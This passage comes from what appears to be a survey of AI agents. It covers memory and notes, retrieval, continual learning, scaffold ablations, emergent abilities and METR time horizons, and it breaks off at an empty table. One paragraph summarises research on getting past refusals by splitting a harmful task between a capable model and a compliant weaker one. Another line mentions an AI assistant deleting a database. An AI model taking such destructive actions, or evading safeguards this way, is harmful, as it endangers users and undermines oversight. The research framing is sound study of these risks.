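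Notes can also preserve mistakes. Suppose one batch of 200 appointment reminders fails, and the booking agent writes in its notes that the email service allows only 100 an hour. The real cause was an expired password, but every later session sends no more than 100 reminders an hour. An outsider who can add text to the notes can do more harm, and notes can gradually change an agent's behaviour even without an attacker.

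### Retrieval from a store

After two months, the booking agent may have too many notes to read at the start of every session. A scaffold can keep them in a database and load only the few that seem relevant. MemGPT, a research system from 2023, made this idea popular. Its design is based on virtual memory, which an operating system uses to move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk. In MemGPT, the context window is the small memory, and the model itself calls functions to save text to the database or search it.

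Many stores search by meaning. A separate model turns each note into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that notes with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same for the query. The scaffold then computes

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

for the query q and each note d, and returns the notes with the highest values. The search tool in *FutureSim*, a forecasting test that appears below, combines this method with a keyword search and returns five passages of 512 tokens. Each search therefore adds at most about 2,560 tokens to the context, although the archive contains more than seven million articles.

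Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong notes. A query about "reminders not arriving" might miss a note about the monthly limit on text messages, and the agent would have no sign that the note existed. Search can also mix up old and new versions of the same fact, because a price list from March and its replacement from May have nearly identical vectors. Some systems try to prevent this by editing the store. Mem0, for instance, extracts individual facts from conversations and adds, updates or deletes entries.

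### Saved skills

A skill is a stored procedure for a kind of task, written as instructions and sometimes accompanied by code. The booking agent might save the steps for publishing a new version of the site: run the tests, back up the database, upload the files and make a trial booking. In a later session, the agent gets a list of skill names and opens the one it needs, so an unused skill takes up almost no context. The publishing skill goes out of date if the hosting company changes its upload procedure.

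An agent also has to save the skill in the first place, and adding memory features can make it worse at this. *PAST-Bench* (2026) runs the same agent with its stored information switched on and off, and measures the benefit of persistence as the difference in score. In one case, the agent had two sessions to learn how to do a database migration, a change to the way a database organises its records. It looked at its list of skills in both sessions but never wrote a new one, so the test sessions had nothing to reuse. When the researchers removed one of the agent's extra memory features, it became clearer where a procedure belonged. The agent then saved a migration skill in its first session and opened it in both tests, and the benefit on tasks of this type rose from 0.085 to 0.108.

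### Experiments with and without memory

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, replayed three months of news to agents, one day at a time. The agents forecast 330 events from January to March 2026, all of them later than the models' training data. On each simulated day, an agent could search the news up to that date, see how earlier questions had turned out, revise any of its forecasts and move on to the next day. For each question it could offer up to five answers with probabilities, and its score was

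1 − Σ (p(o) − 1[o = y])²,

where the sum covers the agent's answers o and the correct answer y, p(o) is the probability the agent gave, and 1[o = y] is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. An agent that gives 60% to the right answer and 30% to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.75. Making no forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores −1.

Goel and colleagues measured the value of memory by stopping agents from writing notes. All three models they tested this way did worse. With notes, agents could reuse lessons from questions that had already resolved. When a search found only weak evidence, they tended to keep a sensible earlier estimate, while agents without notes started again and often moved too far towards a plausible story. But agents sometimes treated reasons in their earlier notes as established facts and became overconfident, another case of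 the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

Even with notes, the agents made poor use of what they had seen. GPT-5.5, the best of them, got 24.8% of its top answers right when it updated its forecasts day by day, but 31.2% when the researchers asked it each question afresh, one day before the outcome. Part of that gap may come from giving each question its own session, which allows more attention to it. In another test, Goel and colleagues started every agent from the forecasts of the weakest one. Although the agents saw their negative scores along the way, they didn't revise their forecasts enough, and all still ended below 0, the score for making no forecasts.

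In *AstroMemBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate spacecraft, how much memory helps depends heavily on whether the agent has restarted. The test compares a baseline agent with two that have external memory, one using Mem0 and the other plain retrieval, on the same 2,240 cases.

| External memory | Gain over baseline, same session | Gain over baseline, after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 4.43 points | 54.61 points |
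| Plain retrieval | 5.50 points | 38.33 points |

Within a session, the baseline agent could still see the complete history, so external memory added little. The restart removed that history, which made a large gain from external memory almost inevitable. The comparison between the two memory systems is more informative. They performed about equally within a session, but Mem0 was 16 points ahead after the restart. A test confined to one session would have missed this difference.

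The form of the stored information also matters. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave a forecasting agent a tool for replacing its raw search results with a structured record. Each time the agent uses the tool, it overwrites its current probabilities and to-do list but only adds to its evidence and search history, so a later summary can't erase an earlier finding. On 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, this reduced an untrained model's average squared error from 0.221 to 0.193, compared with 0.134 for the market's own forecasts.

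Comparisons like these are easy to get wrong. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes a research team that discovered its memory system had been saving records that nothing read, so in all its earlier tests the agents "with memory" had been running without any. The team had also run the memory version first in all eight pairs of tests, while its servers became about 3.5 times slower over several days. Random variation could move scores by 0.09 to 0.10, more than any of the differences from the baseline that the team had been ready to publish.

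*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a third version to such tests, in which the agent gets the raw record of its earlier work instead of edited notes. Without it, researchers can't tell whether the editing helped or whether any access to the past would have helped as much. Salle and colleagues tried something similar, saving the full history to a file alongside each summary. This brought no improvement, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), stored memory raised an agent's average score, but the gains were uneven across domains, and hints that weren't based on stored memory made the agent worse at airline customer service.

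### Changing the weights

All these methods change what the model reads. Continual learning in the strict sense changes the model itself, for example by training it on the clinic owner's corrections. This training makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, which affect every later answer without taking up any of the context window. It can also teach the model things that are hard to put into words, such as which page layouts the owner finds cluttered. Yang and colleagues describe an intermediate form, latent memory, in which the system stores some of the model's internal calculations. This saves rereading, but people can't read or edit the stored calculations as they can text.

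New learning can erase old learning because the same weights serve many tasks. Training moves the weights θ a small step against the gradient of the error on the new examples, g_new:

θ′ = θ − η g_new,

where η is the size of the step. The error on an old task then changes by approximately −η (g_old · g_new), where g_old is that task's gradient. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the old task benefits. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the error on the old task rises. After thousands of such steps, a model that has become excellent at one clinic's website may have become worse at writing letters to patients. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training, which takes more computation, or by freezing the original weights and training a small addition, which limits how much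 the model can learn.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

Feedback is as sparse here as it is for long-term planning. The owner might say once, after a month, that the site "feels slow". Feedback can also be misleading. Chai and colleagues examined 150 attempts at 30 live forecasting questions and found that forecasts with errors in their reasoning were correct about as often as those without. A model trained only on the outcomes would often learn from bad reasoning that happened to succeed. To avoid this, they had another model grade each stage of the research without knowing the outcome. Their agent's error on the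 Polymarket questions fell to 0.147, but the method depends on how well the grader judges the research.

Each changed model also needs fresh testing. A developer can now test one set of weights before release and give every customer the same one. If a thousand clinics each had an agent that updated its weights once a week, they would produce 52,000 different models in a year, and the original tests would not strictly apply to any of them. Mistakes would also be harder to undo. The owner can delete a false note about the email service, but a developer who discovers a harmful change in the weights may have to restore an older copy and lose everything the agent has learned since that copy was saved.

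### Forecasts of continual learning

In June 2025, Patel wrote that a main reason he expected transformative AI later than many others did was that models lack continual learning. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for podcast work, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. After a few corrections, a model would start to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Patel compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

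Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a similar view that October, predicting that the "year of agents" would turn out to be a decade, according to Willison (2025). Karpathy meant an agent that could replace an employee or an intern, and counted the lack of continual learning among the obstacles. In the same month, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but close to zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues thought very long context windows could compensate for this weakness but would not scale to weeks of work.

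Others doubted that the weakness would hold agents back for so long. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. On this view, models lag behind people only in degree, because they are worse at judging their own work and need more examples. Greenblatt also thought that something else limited agents on most useful tasks. Coding agents at the time couldn't match a person given three hours, and three hours is too short for learning on the job to matter much. Another commenter, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, gave a 50% chance of continual learning by the end of 2028, expecting AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

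Long contexts and good notes might also make weight changes unnecessary for many jobs. Nijkamp and colleagues argue that any method of updating weights should have to preserve more than a well-organised set of files does. Their agent worked for ten days from files alone, though on a single project with a clear goal. Long contexts alone would not be enough, since one *FutureSim* run by GPT-5.5 used 12.4 million tokens, about twelve times the capacity of a million-token window. Notes suit knowledge that someone can state, such as the rule about billing or the reason for loading 50 names. They are a poor substitute for practice when a skill is hard to describe, as in Patel's saxophone example. The *FutureSim* agents also had trouble learning even from written feedback.

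Companies have so far put much of their effort into text. According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic now offers developers automatic summaries and a tool that clears old results from the context, and reports that clearing alone improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has its model summarise its own work during reinforcement learning. This kind of training could reduce the information lost in compaction, but the model's weights still don't change once it is in use.

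Patel has since moved to much earlier dates. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was still doubtful about the short term, arguing that laboratories close to building a human-like learner would not need to train models skill by skill to use web browsers and Excel. By 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

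Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that poor learning abilities limit today's models, noting that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do a video editor's job. But Patel now thinks that AI research has enough measurable targets for AI to automate it, and that the automated research would then produce more general abilities within about a year. The *AI 2027* writer had made much the same argument in a comment on Patel's essay in June 2025. If the argument is right, AI could learn well on the job well before 2032, but only if models that still lack this ability can do the research needed to develop it.

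## What the combination adds and when it counts as emergent

Better memory would help some agents much more than others, depending on what their planning and tools can already do. Researchers estimate how much each part contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing what surrounds it.

### Gains measured in training compute

An early attempt put all such gains on one scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a browser or building an agent around it. For each one they tried to estimate the compute-equivalent gain,

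CEG = C′ / C,

where C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the amount that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. A gain of 5 on a benchmark means that the improvement is worth as much there as five times the training compute.

The gains varied greatly by task. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. It showed no significant gain on translation, although one of its tools was a translator. A system that looked up stored text gained 43 on one dataset and almost nothing on two others. An agent built on GPT-3.5 outscored plain GPT-4 by more than 10 on a programming test, but it used about 80 times as much compute per answer.

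Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they drew on may have reported the benchmarks on which their methods did best. A gain can also be high because extra training helps little with a task, even if the improvement itself is small. For agents, the measure often can't be applied, because no amount of training lets a bare model save a file or open a web page, so there is no C′ to estimate.

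It was also unclear how gains combine. If they multiplied, two improvements that each matched a 20-fold increase in training compute would together match a 400-fold increase, and a third would bring that to 8,000-fold. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to check.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Later researchers mostly compared agents with one another, and their results differ widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports scores on a small version of *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold designed for such work and 34% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

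*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three widely used harnesses and, as a control that earlier comparisons lacked, reran many of the same pairings with nothing changed. It found much smaller differences between harnesses than those comparisons had. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of tasks, 8 of 12 differences between harnesses were within 5 percentage points. The larger differences depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another.

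These results are compatible if the first few abilities matter most. Even the simplest harness that Liu and Han tested, mini-SWE-agent, lets a model run commands on a computer, so the model can already read, edit and test code. Extra tools make this more convenient but add few new possibilities. The experiment gives little evidence about lasting memory, because each attempt at a task started from scratch.

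*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added five parts to mini-SWE-agent, separately and then together, and tested them mainly on ProgramBench, a program-rebuilding benchmark. File-handling tools and helpers for specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, brought the most consistent gains. Compressing the context and adding general-purpose helpers could lower the score. All the parts together added 7.4 points for one model and 6.2 for another. In a separate comparison with a full commercial-style harness, extra complexity helped mainly the weaker models on bug fixing, but the stronger models benefited more on open-ended projects. Scaffolds may therefore become more valuable as models improve, at least for the work that open-ended autonomy requires.

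### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and repeat the test with everything else unchanged. Several recent ablations use GAIA, a set of questions that may require web searches, attached files and many steps of reasoning. *ToolSelf* (2026) describes an agent that can change its sub-goals and tools during a task and carry knowledge from one stage to the next. The agent in *Mem²Evolve* (2026) writes new tools and remembers them along with its experience. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tests a group of small agents that share a structured memory.

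| System | Test | Full score | Part removed | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSelf | GAIA | 35.2% | Carried-over knowledge | 27.3% |
| ToolSelf | GAIA | 35.2% | Sub-goal planning | 30.9% |
| ToolSelf | GAIA | 35.2% | Adjustable toolbox | 33.3% |
| Mem²Evolve | GAIA | 76.3% | Tool creation | 21.7% |
| Mem²Evolve | GAIA | 76.3% | Agent memory | 74.7% |
| Mem²Evolve | Travel planning | 59.3% | Tool creation | 57.2% |
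| Mem²Evolve | Travel planning | 59.3% | Agent memory | 49.4% |
| Small agents | GAIA | 23.0% | Web search | 13.3% |
| Small agents | Competition maths | 55.0% | Structured memory | 36.7% |

Which part matters most depends on the task. Without the ability to make tools, Mem²Evolve lost 55 points on GAIA but only 2 on travel planning, where it depended more on memory. Adding a part can also lower performance. The small agents scored 58.3% on competition maths without web search, 3 points more than with it.

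On GAIA's hardest level, ToolSelf's score fell from 11.5% to 3.85% whichever of the three parts was missing. This would be expected if difficult tasks need all three parts at once, but it is weak evidence because the drop was from three tasks solved to one, out of 26.

How a scaffold presents its tools can matter as much as the tools themselves. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) reports that an agent passed 75.1% of the tasks on ToolBench, a test of calling outside services. Its pass rate fell to 16.1% when it had to call the same services using their raw technical specifications. With simplified specifications but no check on the results, it passed 47.6%.

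The clearest losses from removing an agent's memory system come in work spread over several sessions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of linked tasks in which the completion rate fell from over 80% to about 45% when a long context replaced an active memory system.

An ablation result holds only for the configuration tested, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out. *AgentOrchestra* (2025) built up a system in stages, and its GAIA score rose from 36.5% to 57.1% with a research agent, 72.8% with a browser, 79.1% with an analysis agent and 89.0% with a tool-maker. The tool-maker added only about 10 points, while Mem²Evolve lost 55 without its own. The systems differ in other ways, but a tool-maker added last probably has less left to improve.

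Researchers can measure such interactions directly by testing every combination of two parts. *RPMS* (2026) does this for rules and memory in ALFWorld, a household text game. A standard ReAct agent using a small Llama model succeeded 36% of the time. Adding rules alone raised this by 15 percentage points, and adding memory to the rules raised it by another 9. The paper also tests memory without rules, because the 9-point gain doesn't show what memory does alone, and concludes that memory is useful only under some conditions.

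### How one weak part holds back the whole

A simple calculation shows why a part can seem worthless in one agent and decisive in another. Suppose that a task needs planning, tools and memory, that the three fail independently, and that any failure ruins the task. The chance of success is then

S = P × T × M,

where P, T and M are the reliabilities of the three parts. If planning and tools each work 95% of the time but memory works only 10% of the time, the agent succeeds in 9% of its attempts. Perfecting both planning and tools would raise that only to 10%, while raising memory to 95% would bring it to 86%.

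| Planning | Tools | Memory | Average of the parts | Success of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 67% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

In this formula, success rises in direct proportion to the reliability of memory, so the agent improves no more abruptly than its memory does. The improvement can still surprise someone who tracks only the average of the three scores, which would rise by less than half while success rose more than ninefold.

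Memory's reliability can also rise abruptly, because errors compound over many lookups. If a task requires 20 correct lookups, raising the reliability of each from 89% to 99.7% raises the chance that all 20 are correct from about 10% to 94%, and an agent that had nearly always failed begins to succeed most of the time.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) proposes a similar explanation for sudden learning in image generators. To combine several features in one picture, a generator must first learn to produce each of them, so the combined ability appears quickly once it has learned the last one.

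In real agents, the three parts aren't independent. The same model plans, writes the tool calls and decides what to save, so a confusing task may make all three fail together. But this changes the example very little. No matter how the failures are related, the agent's success rate can't be higher than that of its weakest part or lower than P + T + M − 2. With memory at 10%, the agent can't succeed more than 10% of the time. With all three parts at 95%, its success rate must be between 85% and 95%.

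The formula fails more seriously when one part can replace another or change how well another works. An agent that forgets why a page loads 50 names at a time might rediscover the reason by running a test. ToolSelf still solved 27.3% of the GAIA tasks without carried-over knowledge, so those tasks evidently didn't require it. A fault in memory can also lower P, as when a false note about an email limit leads a good planner to produce a bad plan.

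The agent may also have other weak parts. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, large jumps in overall ability are rare partly because, when several problems all need solving, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. Suppose the task in the example also calls for judgement about a vague goal, which the agent gets right 30% of the time. The same improvement in memory would then raise success from 3% to 26%, instead of from 9% to 86%. An abrupt change is most likely when the part that improves is the last serious obstacle.

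### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden improvements in single models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a test that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply.

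Techniques can behave the same way. Chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. A scaffold that fails with today's model may therefore work with the next one, as StackBlitz found with its app builder.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose a model must write a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%. If only a perfect answer counts, and errors are independent, its score rises from 3% to 59%. Measuring the same improvement by the average number of wrong digits gives a smooth fall from 2.5 to 0.5.

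Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the correct option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a suitable cut-off. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, that there was no evidence of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. But he was talking about larger and smaller models, not agents that have tools their models lack. Schaeffer and colleagues also state that they don't rule out real emergent abilities.

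Some jumps in ability still appear when performance is scored on a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a model can improve on some continuous measures without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones, and reports that sudden gains remain under better-chosen ones. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starting points. The results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so a strict pass mark can't fully explain the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several BIG-Bench tasks, including modular arithmetic, that show jumps under continuous measures.

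A jump may matter even where the scoring explains it. An intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to enter a computer system has not got in. Google DeepMind's paper argues that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may find a smooth measure only after the jump has happened. Partial scores can still give warning, but only if someone knows in advance which step to measure.

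The same paper finds that extreme jumps are rare. On most tasks with reported emergence, the rise was no more than 50 points, and only a few went from chance to above 90%. Its two examples of such a rise each involved roughly ten times as much training compute. But most of this research varies the size of the model and keeps the scaffold fixed, so it is less reassuring about putting a new scaffold around an existing model.

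### Three meanings of the word

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls for a tighter definition of emergent capabilities. For agents, "emergent" can mean that an ability is absent from every part, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody intended it. An ability often fits one of these meanings but not the others. Neither a language model nor a clinic's website can book a check-up alone, but an agent that combines them can, as its developers expected and wanted. GPT-3's arithmetic was hard to predict, but it involved only one model. Nobody intended Replit's assistant to delete a database, but the ability to delete one was ordinary.

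The rise from 9% to 86% in the example above would give the agent an ability that none of its parts has alone. Yet anyone who had measured all three parts and understood how the task depended on them could have predicted the rise. So calling an agent's ability emergent doesn't show that it came without warning, or that the agent has goals of its own.

Combinations of models raise the same issue. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied pairs in which one model is capable but refuses harmful requests, and the other complies but is less capable. A person can give the difficult, harmless parts of a task to the capable model and the easy, harmful parts to the other. In a test that asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw, one pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time.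 The capable model never had to produce anything harmful, so better refusals would not have prevented the misuse.

That pair showed the largest gain. Another weak model succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with help. A language model did the grading, and all the models are now old. Jones and colleagues also found that success tended to rise as either model became more capable. Each model largely lacked the combined ability, but the person who combined them intended it, and a tester looking for complementary strengths could have predicted it.

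### Testing a model without its scaffold

A model that scores low when tested on its own could still make a dangerous agent. It may already plan well enough for a dangerous task and lack only a tool or a usable memory, which someone else can add cheaply after release. Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test models with the best available improvements, treat the results as a lower bound, and leave a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Such tests could still miss a case described in Google DeepMind's paper, in which outsiders discover a better scaffold that works with models already in use. Many users could then gain abilities that nobody had tested.

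The scaffold also affects whether an agent follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests four models in five scaffolds, or harnesses, on cases governed by banking conduct rules. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. For another model, the scaffold made no significant difference. A safety test in one scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in another.

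Developers can't test every scaffold, and Liu and Han's results suggest that for short coding tasks they may not need to, since several good ones often perform alike. They do need to test at least one complete agent, with the tools and lasting memory that users could give it, and to repeat the runs enough to separate real differences from chance. They can also anticipate improvements by artificially supplying a weak part, for example by replacing the agent's own notes with correct ones. In the three-part example, this would raise success from 9% to 90%, showing that poor memory was the main obstacle and that the agent's score would rise sharply if its memory improved.

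## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

A benchmark score gives the share of tasks an agent completes, so it depends on how hard the tasks are. An agent that scores 40% on one test may be better than one that scores 70% on another. METR, the group whose data Ord and Zhao analysed, puts agents from different years on one scale based on how long the same tasks take people. Many forecasts of autonomous agents rely on the resulting measure, called the time horizon.

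### From human times to a curve

METR begins by timing people on the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is 4 hours. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

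METR then connects a model to a scaffold it chose using a small, separate set of tasks. The agent attempts each task about six times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, and P(t) is the agent's predicted chance of completing it. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. The fit gives a value of h and β for each agent. P(t) is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

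To find the horizon for any other success rate p, set P(t) equal to p and solve for t:

tₚ = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, the bracket equals ¼, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, imply a slope of about 0.6 and a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The formula then gives an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. With a slope of 1 and the same 50% horizon, it would be 3 hours.

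| Human time for the task | Predicted success, β = 0.6 | Predicted success, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |
| 167 hours | 17% | 7% |

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

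### Difficulty, not running time

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long it can work unattended. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions and look up less. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon, as in Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day project.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

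The 50% success rate is also an average over different tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it measured at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

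| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |

The doubling time depended on where the trend began. It was 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of this acceleration came from the new tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. The revision lowered the estimate for GPT-4 by 35% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

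Agents soon outgrew the enlarged test too. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, even after METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of some recent models. (The figures in the table predate that correction, which lowered some horizons by up to 20%.) In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee.

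METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports the update's main results: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

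A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at seven months. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued in early 2026 that growth had already reached this pace but would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

### Extending the trend to a month of work

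If the trend continues, the time needed to get from a horizon of H₀ to one of H is

months = D × log₂(H / H₀),

where D is the doubling time in months. A working year of 2,000 hours has about 167 hours in a month. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. Starting from a 40-hour week, as reported for GPT-6 Astra, it takes 2.1.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Time at 3.6 months each | Time at 7 months each |
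|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |

The bottom row gives mid-2027 or early 2028, counting from the November update. An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the date. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were 20 hours instead of 40, the date would be one doubling later, which is 3.6 months on the faster trend. An error in the doubling time, however, affects every doubling still to come.

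The required success rate matters more than either. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, it would be about 4 hours. Reaching 167 hours at 80% would then take 5.4 doublings, or about 19 months at the faster rate and 38 at the slower one, which would move the date to the middle of 2028 or the beginning of 2030. These later dates are more relevant to someone who wants an agent to take over a month-long project, because an agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

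METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential. METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, so it remains unclear how long the growth will continue.

### How much depends on a few long tasks

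The enlarged test of January 2026 contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had successful human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR's Ajeya Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Its few consistent failures could therefore have a large effect on the estimate of how long a task it can finish, and the test had almost no harder tasks to show the limit of its ability.

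The earlier version of the test had a similar weakness at shorter lengths. Commenters on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum thread from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which most of that year's progress had occurred. Most of the tasks that took two to four hours were about cybersecurity, so a company could raise a model's horizon by training it on similar exercises without making it better at long tasks in general.

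The logistic curve fitted to the results can also distort the horizon. In a March 2026 analysis, METR replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This hypothetical agent was at least as good as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Unexpected failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops below 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

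| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
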